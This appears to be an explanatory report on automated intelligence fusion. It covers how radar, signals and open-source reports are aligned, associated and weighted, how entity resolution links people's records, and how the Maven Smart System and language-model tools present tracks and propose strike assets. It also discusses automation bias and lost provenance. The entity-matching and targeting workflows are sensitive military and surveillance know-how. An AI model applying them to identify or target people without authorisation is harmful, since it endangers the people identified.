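# Automated intelligence fusion: how it works, why analysts over-rely on it, and how it is overseen

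## What intelligence fusion is and why agencies automate it

Intelligence fusion combines satellite images, sensor readings, intercepted communications and public information into a single picture or report. Engineers call the computing side data fusion, in which software combines data from several sources into one estimate of where something is, what it is, or what is going on around it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use the results to follow ships and aircraft, warn of attacks and choose targets. Most of the public evidence about this work comes from the United States. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) reviews the literature, finds it mostly American, and cautions that agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret.

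In a hypothetical case of fusion, a radar satellite passes over a cloudy sea at six in the morning and records a hull about 180 metres long. This type of radar works through cloud and picks out the outlines of objects, as the chief executive of the imaging firm Maxar Intelligence told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). The image therefore gives the ship's position and size, but not its name. Twenty minutes later, a listening post picks up a radio call from somewhere inside an area 15 kilometres across. A public shipping database lists the name and owner of a cargo vessel of about the right length that reported its position at four o'clock.

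Before the software can judge whether all three reports concern the same ship, it must put them on a common clock and a common map. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for US defence engineers, calls this step alignment. At 12 knots, the vessel in the database would have travelled about 44 kilometres between four and six, so the software must project its old position forward along its course before comparing it with the hull detected by radar. In the next step, which the lexicon calls data association, the software generates and scores hypotheses about which detections come from the same object, then chooses among them.

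The match can be wrong for several reasons. If a second ship of similar length is sailing eight kilometres away, the radio call could have come from either. It could also have come from a fishing boat too small for the radar to detect, or the cargo vessel's crew may have reported a false position. The ship on radar is named only through the match, so a wrong match attaches an accurate name to the wrong ship.

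If the match is correct, the user gets the ship's position from the radar, its identity from the database and some idea of its business from the radio. No single source could supply all three. A track is the system's continuously updated estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. A fused product is whatever the user finally receives, such as a track, a map display, an identification or a written report.

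### The kinds of intelligence

Agencies sort intelligence by how they collect it. The radar image belongs to geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which covers imagery, maps and other data tied to a place. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) leads this work. The radio call belongs to signals intelligence (SIGINT), which comes from intercepted signals. Its best-known branch is communications intelligence, which White defines as information drawn from foreign communications by someone other than the intended recipient. Other kinds include human intelligence, which case officers gather from people they recruit, and acoustic intelligence, which navies use to recognise ships and submarines by their sound.

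The database entry is open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Besides newspapers and social media, this category includes other kinds of material. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, part of the 2021 final report of the US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also counts official records, academic publications, industry reports and commercial satellite imagery. By that list, a picture bought from a private satellite firm is both open-source and geospatial intelligence, so the categories overlap. Open material can also be harmful. Volz, Pager and Barnes point out in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that data sold by vendors can be highly revealing once somebody combines it with other data.

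In all-source analysis, an analyst judges what all the available kinds of intelligence show together. This comes late in the intelligence cycle, in which decision-makers set priorities, collectors gather data, processors turn the data into usable information, analysts assess it, and the finished intelligence goes back to the decision-makers. Blanchard and Taddeo place the main uses of AI in the middle of that cycle, from processing to the finished product. Transcribing the radio call is processing, while linking the call to the hull already involves some analysis.

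### From signal to threat: the JDL levels

The standard vocabulary for dividing up fusion comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Defense Department committee that oversaw military research. Its data fusion group drew up a model in the late 1980s. The original definition of fusion was long and written in military terms, and it covered everything from estimates of position and identity to assessments of threats. In a retrospective published by the International Society of Information Fusion (ISIF, 2023), five of the model's developers shortened it to "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be anything from a radio pulse to an army.

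The model sorts fusion into numbered levels. The early version began at Level 1, and a revision in the late 1990s added Level 0.

| Level | What the process estimates | In the ship example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signal | Features inside the raw data from a sensor | The return of a hull against the clutter of the sea |
| 1: object | The position, movement and identity of one thing | A track of a 180-metre cargo vessel with a name and a course |
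| 2: situation | Relationships among things | The vessel has slowed to meet a naval supply ship |
| 3: impact (originally "threat") | Likely courses of action and their consequences | The vessel could deliver its cargo to a blockaded port by nightfall |
| 4: process | How well the system itself is working | The satellite's positions are running two kilometres too far east |

Level 4 has never fitted the model well. It originally included deciding what to collect next, but the developers later moved that task out of fusion and into sensor management. The numbers also wrongly suggest that the levels follow a fixed sequence. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues stress in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (2004) that a system need not run the levels in order and may go straight from a single object to its likely impact. They add that one thing can belong to several levels at once. For example,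 a system can treat an infantry brigade as an object when tracking it as a unit and as a situation when working out how its parts relate.

"We made it up", the developers write in the ISIF retrospective, and others have kept revising it. The preprint *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming schemes still in use. "Level 2" can mean situation assessment in one and merging sensor features in another, so a vendor's claim to offer "Level 2 fusion" means little unless the vendor names the scheme.

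### What the machine estimates and what the analyst judges

In 2004, machines generally handled the lower levels of fusion, signals and objects, while people handled the higher levels, situations and threats. Llinas and colleagues wrote that the higher levels were the hardest to automate because they call for reasoning and inference. In 2023 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, said AI could point an analyst towards what might be intent but still could not determine it, according to Defense One's *Swamped with cybersecurity data, NGA hopes ChatGPT-like tools can help* (2023).

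Others doubt that this division of work between software and analysts will last. The 1991 lexicon already listed enemy intent among the things that a fusion process should estimate, and the developers of the JDL model see no fundamental reason why machines cannot do higher-level fusion. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports the view of Sean Batir, a former technology chief for the Pentagon's AI effort at NGA, that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. These models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions, summarise and draft. Batir's view is one practitioner's account rather than a test result, and he says only that the models can help interpret intent, not that they can determine it. Still, it would be unwise to define the analyst's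 job as whatever software cannot yet do.

Machine fusion and the analyst are better distinguished by what each contributes. Machine fusion produces an estimate from the reports it receives and the assumptions built into it. The analyst judges whether those reports are credible, whether an explanation outside the system's categories fits better, and what the answer means for the person who has to act. *AI and expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events because they cannot be present themselves. Automated fusion adds another delegation inside the service, from the analyst to the software, so whoever reads the final report depends on both the analyst and the software.

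### Why agencies automate

The usual argument for automating fusion is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, then one of the largest commercial satellite-imaging firms, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, a Maxar presentation (Wyand, 2022), puts the firm's daily capacity at 3.8 million square kilometres. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the two figures imply a pace of about 22 square kilometres an hour, or a little over a third of Manhattan, which is believable for careful work. But the estimate comes from a company that sells both imagery and automated analysis of it, and it assumes that somebody wants every square kilometre examined. The same assumption underlies a 2017 remark by NGA's then director, quoted by Blanchard and Taddeo, that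 the agency would need eight million imagery analysts to go through by hand everything it expected to collect over 20 years.

Defense One reported that NGA's chief information officer, Gary Buchanan, counted 70,000 events a second arriving at the agency's cybersecurity centre, which defends its networks. A Cipher Brief opinion piece about the future of intelligence analysis presents this figure as the number of new data points NGA was taking in each second as of 2023, but the figure doesn't measure how much imagery or intelligence reaches analysts.

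Counts of incoming imagery depend on what is included. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, put the weekly intake of commercial images at more than 50,000 in a speech one May and at 10,000 in an interview that November. The agency told Defense Daily that the lower number covered only "operationally relevant" images, so on those figures about four in five images were not. There is less doubt that the volume is growing. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* projects that geospatial data could triple over five to ten years. Faster software may not keep up. Defense Daily's *NGA's Latency For Imagery Improves But More Data Requires More Compute* reports that the agency was processing imagery 80 percent faster than a year earlier, but that its director warned the gain could shrink without more computing power.

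The argument for fusion software is that intelligence sources do not fit together, whereas volume alone would be an argument for software that searches images. Many military sensors came with their own data formats, and before the Maven software, according to CSIS, an analyst might have to consult several disconnected systems, including paper printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme, said in March 2026 that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Nobody appears to have measured this, and Cukor has an interest in defending the programme. But if the true split was even half as lopsided, analysts spent more time joining the data than analysing it.

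Agencies also automate fusion to work faster. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief promises that tasks that take days or weeks will go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further, urging US agencies to run all available data through AI systems before any human analyst reviewed it, and then to join the separate kinds of intelligence into one continuous all-source pipeline, so analysts would start from a fused product.

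### From shared files to language models

The institutional push for intelligence fusion began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when investigators concluded that US agencies had held pieces of the plot that nobody put together. In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies. After the attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, the agencies adopted common standards that require analysts to describe their sources and methods, according to The Cipher Brief. The technical groundwork came later, with a 2013 contract for a commercial cloud service across the intelligence community.

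Project Maven followed in 2017. It was first meant to find objects in drone video using computer vision, because there were more cameras than people to watch their footage, and some video from Iraq and Afghanistan was never reviewed. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over as the main contractor. NGA became responsible for the geospatial part in January 2023. By then the programme did much more than spot vehicles. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, puts many feeds on one map.

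Language models reached this setting in November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to classified networks. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy there. The arrangement soured in 2026 over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but access has still widened. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since reached their own agreements with the Pentagon. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 called for giving three million civilian and military staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". Fusion software had mostly produced tracks and map symbols, but an analyst could now ask a chatbot to read an intercept alongside a shipping record and reply in a paragraph of fluent prose.

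### When the user sees only the result

The ship from the opening example may appear on the screen as a single symbol with a name beside it. Its provenance is the record of where each piece of information came from and what was done to it. Here, that record shows which satellite pass captured the hull, which database supplied the name, and which program matched the two and with what score. Without it, an analyst cannot examine how the match was made and test it.

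An invisible error is one that the user cannot detect from the fused product itself. For example, if the system puts an accurate name on the wrong hull, the symbol looks the same as it would if the match were right.

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst makes a commission error by passing on the wrong name because the system supplied it, and an omission error by overlooking the second ship because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, rejecting machine advice that is better than the alternative. An analyst who once caught the system misnaming a ship may go back to matching reports by hand and do worse. Both can occur in the same office, and a blunt warning against one may well encourage the other.

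## How reports from different sensors are combined mathematically

Fusion software turns raw readings into a named track in five steps. It detects possible objects, aligns the reports in time and place, associates those that belong together, estimates the object's position, and estimates its identity. In *Multisource information fusion for critical infrastructure situation awareness* (2012), Hall traces target tracking back to Gauss, who devised the method of least squares to work out the orbits of asteroids. *An introduction to multisensor data fusion* (1997), a standard tutorial by Hall and James Llinas, draws its techniques from statistics, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence.

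| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Raw readings, such as radar echoes | A list of possible objects, each with a time and place | The designers know how the background noise behaves |
| Alignment | Detections in each sensor's own clock and coordinates | The same detections on one clock and one map | No sensor still has a constant error |
| Association | Aligned detections and existing tracks | Groups of reports about the same object | The stated error sizes are right, and each report comes from one object |
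| Position | Grouped reports with their error sizes | One position with its own error size | The errors are random and independent |
| Identity | Grouped reports and a starting probability | A probability for each possible identity | The reports are independent, and the true identity is on the list |

A real system repeats these steps many times. Llinas and colleagues describe a fusion node that prepares data, associates them and estimates a state, and they note that the node may run several times within one JDL level. They credit Steinberg, Bowman and White's 1999 revision of the JDL model with pointing out that association happens at every level. For example, software has to decide which echoes come from one ship, and later which ships form one convoy.

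### Detection and alignment

A radar detector compares each cell of an image with the background and reports the cells that exceed a threshold. Suppose an image has ten million cells and noise alone pushes one cell in a million over the threshold. Each image will then produce about ten false detections of ships. Whoever sets the threshold can remove most of these by raising it, but will then miss some small boats. The later steps use only the detections that exceed the threshold.

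The designer of a fusion system needs to know how likely a sensor is to detect a ship at a given distance. In ISIF's *Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), the tracking researcher Branko Ristic argues that it is almost impossible to model this precisely and reliably, because detection depends on the weather and on the object's size and reflectivity. Designers use rules of thumb instead. Ristic prefers possibility theory, which represents what can't yet be ruled out and doesn't require exact probabilities.

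Alignment adds uncertainty when the software projects an old position report forward in time. If the cargo vessel's speed could be wrong by one knot, projecting its position two hours ahead can add an error of about 3.7 kilometres, and the software must include this in the uncertainty it passes to the next step.

Constant errors are harder to handle than random ones. Averaging a hundred readings shrinks a random error to a tenth of its size, but if the sensor places everything two kilometres too far east, the average will be off by the same amount. Maurer (2006) describes this problem in missile defence, where radar information cues the infrared seeker on a missile. An error in the missile's position or pointing can shift all of the seeker's tracks by the same offset, so engineers must align the two coordinate frames before pairing the tracks. When many objects are in view, software can look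 for a single shift that makes the two patterns coincide. This doesn't work for a single ship on an empty sea, because there is no pattern to match and an offset between the sensors looks the same as a second ship.

Images add another difficulty because a camera flattens a three-dimensional scene into two dimensions. Hall listed placing image points precisely on a map as a continuing challenge.

### Deciding which reports belong together

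Suppose one sensor measures a ship's distance from the coast as 10 km, with a standard deviation of 2 km, and a second sensor measures it as 13 km, with a standard deviation of 1 km. The standard deviation is the typical size of a sensor's error, and about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the truth. The variance is the standard deviation squared, so it is 4 km² for the first sensor and 1 km² for the second.

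The usual association test is whether the gap between the reports is too large for their errors to explain. The gap is 3 km. Squaring it and dividing by the summed variance of 5 gives 9/5, or 1.8. If both reports describe one ship, and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, this ratio exceeds 3.84 only one time in 20. The pair passes the test because 1.8 is below 3.84.

Suppose the second sensor gives 16 km instead. The squared difference is 36 and the ratio is 7.2, well over the limit. Fewer than one in a hundred pairs of reports of the same ship would be this far apart, so the software rejects the match and may start a new track. The same test works for positions on a map, but because it compares two coordinates, the 95 percent limit rises to 5.99.

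Passing the test is weak evidence that two reports describe the same ship. With these two sensors, any pair of reports less than about 4.4 km apart will pass, including reports of two different ships. With less precise sensors, whose standard deviations were 4 km and 3 km, reports 9.8 km apart would still pass, so an imprecise report can match almost any other report nearby. A stricter limit would pass fewer false pairs but reject more true ones. The 95 percent limit already rejects one true pair in 20, which can leave one ship with two tracks.

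When several ships are close together, the software has to consider the matches jointly. For example, suppose tracks A and B are at 10 km and 13 km, two new reports are at 12 km and 16 km, and the summed variance is still 5. The 12 km report is nearest to B, but giving it to B leaves A with the 16 km report, which fails the test, and the two ratios add up to 7.4. Giving the 12 km report to A and the 16 km report to B lowers the total to 2.6, so the software should prefer that assignment even though it doesn't match the closest pair. Ten tracks and ten reports allow more than 3.6 million one-to-one assignments, so practical programs use shortcuts to avoid listing them all.

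When two ships pass close together and then separate, radar may not show whether they crossed paths or both turned back. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps both histories, scores each one as new reports arrive, and drops those that score badly. But if each round of reports allows two choices, ten rounds produce 1,024 histories, so the software has to discard most of them early and may discard the right one. Kalandros, Trailović and colleagues, in *Tutorial on Multisensor Management and Fusion Algorithms for Target Tracking*, suggest reducing the computing load by dividing the processing among computers and managing what the sensors observe.

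Another approach, probabilistic data association, updates a track with a blend of all the plausible reports, each weighted by how likely it is to belong to that track. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adopted a joint version for its tracking system ARTAS. As Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom explain in ISIF's magazine, this version stops the tracks of neighbouring aircraft from merging.

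### Estimating position

Once the software has accepted the reports at 10 km and 13 km as one ship, it combines them by inverse-variance weighting, which gives each report a weight of one divided by its variance. The first report gets 1/4, or 0.25, and the second gets 1/1, or 1. The combined position is

(0.25 × 10 + 1 × 13) ÷ 1.25 = 12.4 km.

The combined variance is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, so the standard deviation is about 0.89 km. The combined estimate is much closer to the better sensor's reading than to the other sensor's, and it is slightly more precise than the better sensor alone.

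The standard deviation of 0.89 km depends only on the error sizes assigned to the two reports, not on how closely the reports agree. It would be the same if the software had skipped the association test and merged the reports at 10 km and 16 km. The software would then show one ship at 14.8 km, apparently known to within a kilometre, when there may be no ship there.

Fusion improves an estimate more when the sensors have different weaknesses. Hall and Llinas, in *Multisensor Data Fusion*, give the example of a radar and an infrared camera observing the same aircraft. The radar measures distance accurately but direction poorly, while the camera measures direction accurately but cannot measure distance. Their combined reports locate the aircraft within a much smaller region than either report could alone. The calculation is still inverse-variance weighting, with a table of numbers called a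 covariance matrix in place of each single variance.

Ships move, so the software needs a way to update the estimate. The Kalman filter does this in a repeating cycle. It predicts where the object should be by now, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain, K, is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's variance and the measurement's variance. If the first sensor's 10 km is the prediction and the second sensor's 13 km is the measurement, K is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. The new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 3, which is 12.4 km again. The filter repeats this inverse-variance weighting with each new measurement and forecasts the target's movement in between.

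Suppose the ship is heading directly away from the coast at 20 km an hour. Fifteen minutes later the filter predicts a distance of 17.4 km. It also raises the variance, say from 0.8 to 1, because the ship may have changed speed. If a new measurement then gives 18 km with a variance of 1, K is one half, so the estimate becomes 17.7 km and the standard deviation falls to about 0.71 km.

As the filter's uncertainty shrinks, so does K, and new measurements move the estimate less. This smooths out noise while the ship holds its course, but a filter built for steady motion falls behind when the ship turns sharply. The interacting multiple model method runs several Kalman filters side by side, one for each kind of motion, and weights them by how well each fits the latest reports. Blom and his co-authors describe an early version for aircraft with four kinds of motion: steady flight, a change of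 speed, a right turn and a left turn. Its performance on live radar data helped persuade Eurocontrol to start developing ARTAS, which by 2023 was working in 43 member states. Even in ARTAS, a single false reading can look like the start of a turn.

The Kalman filter gives exact results only if the motion and the measurements follow linear equations and the errors are bell-shaped. Simon Maskell of the University of Liverpool writes in the same ISIF issue that real problems rarely meet those conditions. Suppose a ship has gone behind an island and could come out on either side. A single bell curve might put the ship's most likely position in the middle of the island. A particle filter represents the uncertainty with many sample positions, so it can keep one cluster of samples on each side. It moves every sample forward, weights the samples by how well they fit each new report, and replaces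 those that fit poorly with copies of those that fit well.

Better mathematics cannot always make up for limited sensor data. Engineers had hoped that particle filters would improve tracking from bearings alone, where the sensor gives a direction but no distance. Maskell concludes that particle filters arguably brought no significant gain, because the difficulty lay in the tracking problem itself rather than in the older filters.

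### Estimating identity

Identifying a ship requires a different calculation, because categories such as tanker and warship can't be averaged. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a ship is a naval supply ship, and 1 percent of ships its size in the area are. An image classifier reports a match, which it does for 60 percent of supply ships and 3 percent of other ships. A match is therefore 20 times as likely if the ship is a supply ship, so the report's likelihood ratio is 20. A listening post then picks up a type of radio signal that 50 percent of supply ships send but only 5 percent of other ships do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10.

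Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 99, multiplied by 20 for the classifier match and by 10 for the radio report, become 200 to 99, or a probability of about 67 percent. Counting ships gives the same result. Out of 10,000 ships, 100 are supply ships and 9,900 are not. The classifier matches 60 of the supply ships and 297 of the others, so the probability after the classifier alone is 17 percent. The radio report narrows these to 30 supply ships and about 15 others, which raises the probability to about two-thirds.

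The starting probability, or prior, matters as much as the reports. The same two reports would give 17 percent if one ship in a thousand were a supply ship, and 96 percent if one in ten were. When a screen shows only the final figure, the analyst cannot see which prior was used, and it may be only a guess about the traffic in those waters.

Bayes' rule also divides the probability only among the identities on its list, so the probabilities add up to 100 percent even if the ship belongs to a class that nobody entered. An alternative, the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, lets a report support a whole group, such as "some kind of naval vessel", or leave part of the belief uncommitted. This is useful when a sensor can narrow down the identity without determining it, although the output is harder to interpret as ordinary probabilities.

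Military systems have to combine evidence about the identities of many objects at once. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001) describes a testbed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that did this with simulated scenarios. It combined evidence from receivers that pick up a target's emissions and sensors that recognise targets without their cooperation.

Reports from people can be combined in the same way if someone can put numbers on them. Hall asks how software should turn a sentence such as "I see a man near the car" into a quantity, and how it should judge whether the observer is reliable and truthful. This has also been tried outside intelligence. In the ISIF magazine, Lawrence Stone and Keith Barron describe combining old Spanish records and maps with modern geological data to produce a probability map for Logroño, a lost gold-mining settlement in Ecuador. Barron's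 mining company announced in 2022 that it had found the settlement in a high-probability part of the map. The claim comes from the searchers themselves, and their evidence is gold in the river, not the remains of a town.

### Matching names and accounts

Much intelligence consists of names, telephone numbers, company records and online accounts rather than positions. The association problem is then to decide which of these refer to the same person or organisation, a task called entity resolution. The software first puts spellings, alphabets and date formats into a standard form, much as a tracker aligns coordinates. A million records make about 500 billion pairs, so it then selects only the pairs worth comparing, such as those that share a birth year. Finally, it scores each selected pair and links those above a threshold.

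A common way of scoring a possible match treats each field as separate evidence of identity. Suppose an intercepted message gives a man's surname and date of birth, he is one of a million people in a travel database, and one record matches both details. If the database records each field correctly 95 percent of the time, and one stranger in 20,000 shares his date of birth, the matching date has a likelihood ratio of 19,000. If one person in 1,000 has his surname, the matching surname has a ratio of 950. Multiplying the starting odds of one in a million by both ratios gives a probability of about 95 percent that the record is his. If one person in 100 has the surname, the probability drops to about 64 percent.

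A program that counts matching fields but ignores how common the values are will do badly with common names. The calculation also assumes that the fields vary independently, which is wrong for twins, who share both a surname and a date of birth. Many systems send middling scores to a person for review. Systems also need a rule for chains of matches. If record A matches B, and B matches C, the software may merge all three without comparing A with C, and one bad link can then join the histories of two people.

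### Raw data, features or decisions

Software can combine data from several sensors at different stages of processing. Early fusion merges the raw data, while late fusion merges the conclusions that each sensor's software has already reached. Between these stages, software can merge features, which are measurements drawn from the data, such as a hull's length or a signal's frequency. Researchers use the terminology loosely. For example, *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) uses "data fusion" to mean merging raw data, but also calls decision fusion a special case of data fusion.

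In the classical approach, early fusion works only for sensors that measure the same physical thing. Hall and Llinas give two cameras or two acoustic sensors as examples, and say that data from unlike sensors must be combined later, at the feature or decision stage. Early fusion also requires every sensor to send its raw data to a central computer. Extracting features first reduces the amount of data sent, but *Data fusion techniques for fault diagnosis of industrial machines* (2022) warns that the result is generally less accurate, because some information is lost before it reaches the fusion software. The survey covers factory machinery, but the same loss would affect a ship's radar image.

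Late fusion can lose even more information. In the supply ship example, suppose each sensor's software must output yes or no, with yes meaning a probability above 50 percent. The classifier's report alone gives 17 percent and the radio report alone gives 9 percent, so both programs output no and a vote between them is unanimous. Yet the two reports together give 67 percent. If each program sent its likelihood ratio instead, the centre could recover the right answer with almost no extra data to transmit.

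Late fusion is still useful when agencies are unwilling or unable to share raw data, or when old equipment outputs only a conclusion. It also preserves each source's separate conclusion, so an analyst can see conflicting conclusions from, for example, radar and a listening post. Early and late fusion are not always the only options. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) classifies methods by their inputs and outputs, and includes some that run in reverse, such as using fused decisions to refine a model that then generates data.

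Learned multimodal models change this arrangement. These are neural networks that take in several kinds of data, such as images, radio signals and text. Typically, one part of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, and other layers combine the lists using weights learned from examples. The network can therefore combine data from different kinds of sensors before drawing a conclusion from any one of them. The developers of the JDL model note in ISIF's magazine that machine learning can infer a situation directly from measurements, without first estimating the individual objects.

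The added flexibility makes the intermediate steps harder to see. A classical tracker computes a ratio that an engineer can check against 3.84, but a network trained from end to end may match the radar image to the radio call internally without reporting any such number. Its confidence score is not automatically a probability, so developers have to compare it with actual outcomes. They also need training examples, and Hall named a shortage of training data as a difficulty for target recognition long before these models existed. The shortage is likely to be worst for rare or secret equipment, which is often what an agency most wants to find.

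Engineers can combine explicit formulas with neural networks. Writing about self-driving cars, Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom recommend keeping a tracker based on known laws of motion and using neural networks for subtler patterns, because learned methods may miss situations that their data do not cover. A fusion system could likewise use a network to recognise hulls and explicit formulas for association and tracking. People could then inspect the association test, but not how the network recognised a hull.

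### The independence assumption

The position of 12.4 km and the probability of 67 percent both rest on the assumption that the reports are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated. The reports should still agree if both sensors are good. For position, independence means that an engineer who knew the ship's true position would learn nothing about the second sensor's error from finding that the first had read too low. For identity, it means that among ships of the same type, a false match by the classifier does not make a false radio match more likely.

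Real trackers often break this condition. If two trackers predict that a ship will hold its course, a turn throws both estimates off in the same direction. Chong, Govaers and Koch, again in the ISIF issue, divide most of the research on this problem into two approaches. Some methods remove the information that the estimates share so that it isn't counted twice. Others calculate how strongly the errors are related and adjust the weights accordingly.

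Both approaches need information about how the estimates arose. Without it, engineers can use covariance intersection, a cautious rule that combines estimates without assuming their errors are independent. For the ship reported at 10 km and 13 km, the rule gives the weaker report no weight and returns the better one unchanged, at 13 km with a standard deviation of 1 km. It can improve precision when the sensors have different weaknesses, as the radar and the infrared camera do, but not when both measure only the same distance.

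## How fusion platforms and language models produce a picture and a report

Armed forces rarely publish the association tests and weighting rules inside their fusion systems. The Pentagon has revealed a little more about its main fusion platform, the Maven Smart System (MSS). Officials have demonstrated it on video, and CSIS has compiled an account from those demonstrations, the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, and unpublished Palantir documents. The account describes fairly well what a user sees and does, but includes very little about the system's mathematics.

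Two tools share the Maven name. As Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* explains, MSS is for sharing military data of all kinds, while NGA Maven is for analysing imagery and video. The Pentagon's AI office runs MSS, and NGA runs NGA Maven. MSS displays detections from Maven's computer-vision models alongside many other kinds of data.

### From feed to map

CSIS, citing Manson's book, reports that MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Unnamed people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and the platform adds the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations.

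The number of feeds does not reliably show how much independent evidence a platform has. If a radar sends its picture to the platform both directly and through a fleet headquarters, the platform receives the same observation twice. Software that assumes the feeds are independent would treat the second copy as confirmation of the first. NGA also shares its detections with partners for use in their own tools, so one detection could reach a headquarters by several routes.

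Computer-vision models search the incoming images for objects. A typical model returns a box around each possible object, a category such as "truck", and a score, and the software shows only the boxes that score above a threshold. MSS shows these boxes in yellow. Whitworth said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that NGA gets millions of detections a day. At ten seconds each, checking one million detections would take a person about 350 eight-hour shifts, so people cannot look at them all.

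NGA therefore runs computer vision before an analyst opens an image. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that the software helps analysts know which images to look at, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The analysts' observations then go back into NGA's AI systems as structured data. This feedback can correct false detections, but it is less useful for objects the software missed, because the new data will contain few examples of them if analysts mostly annotate images the model selected.

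The platform also has to connect detections to people, vehicles and organisations. Palantir's software does this with what the company calls an ontology, a shared data model of objects, their properties and the links between them. Palantir's unpublished documentation describes MSS as "powered by the Palantir Platform", so MSS presumably uses the same design. The cargo vessel from the earlier example would be one object, with its length and course as properties and links to the radar detection, the radio call, the registry entry and the company that owns it. A user could move from the vessel to its owner without knowing which database held each fact.

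A clerk may have copied a link from a registry, or a program may have created it by matching two reports that barely passed the association test. Public descriptions of MSS do not make clear whether users can see where a link came from.

The user sees all of this on a map. In its unpublished documentation, Palantir promises "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", meaning that everyone works from the same picture, so corrections and mistakes can both reach every user at once. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office. Users can switch types of data on and off, and Stanley said the single display replaces the eight or nine systems that decision-makers previously had to look at every day.

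MSS then lets users confirm or reject the AI's labels, a review that CSIS calls "quick and straightforward". In his demonstration, Stanley created a detection and sent it into a workflow with only "left click, right click, left click". CSIS also believes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it cites no test of rigour.

An analyst can also confirm from a picture that an object is a truck, but not that it belongs to the man whose phone was intercepted nearby. The claim about ownership depends on the software's link between two records.

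Once a user selects a target, MSS can propose aircraft or other assets to strike it and rank them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

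DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes an unnamed former senior defence official who calls a platform for understanding a situation and a platform for commanding forces "two fundamentally different things". When staff had to move detections between systems by hand, each handover was slow but gave somebody a chance to ask where the detection had come from. A single interface removes the delay, but it also removes that chance unless its designers build in another point for checking.

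### The language-model layer

MSS uses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. What CSIS reports about the individual tools comes from Palantir's unpublished documents:

- Maven Threads works on documents that users upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information.
- Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code.
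- Machine-Assisted Disclosure helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, and includes a library of disclosure policies that uses a language model.

Anthropic's Claude was the underlying model when CSIS wrote its account in 2026. CSIS could not determine which models would replace it after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Palantir's descriptions name these tools but do not explain in detail how they work. Assistants of this kind usually answer questions about documents by retrieval. The software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the user's question, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model then generates an answer a few letters or a word at a time. If a relevant caveat is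 in a passage the software did not pick, the model generates its answer without it.

Tracks and detections are stored in databases, so a language model answers questions about them differently. It can draft a database query for other software to run, then describe the results in prose. A Palantir blog post from March 2026, which CSIS summarises, describes something close to this. Detections from an outside AI system went into MSS, where AI agents could query and analyse them in ordinary language. In a second example, an agent took detections from drone sensors and suggested what to do next. Both examples are Palantir's own illustrations.

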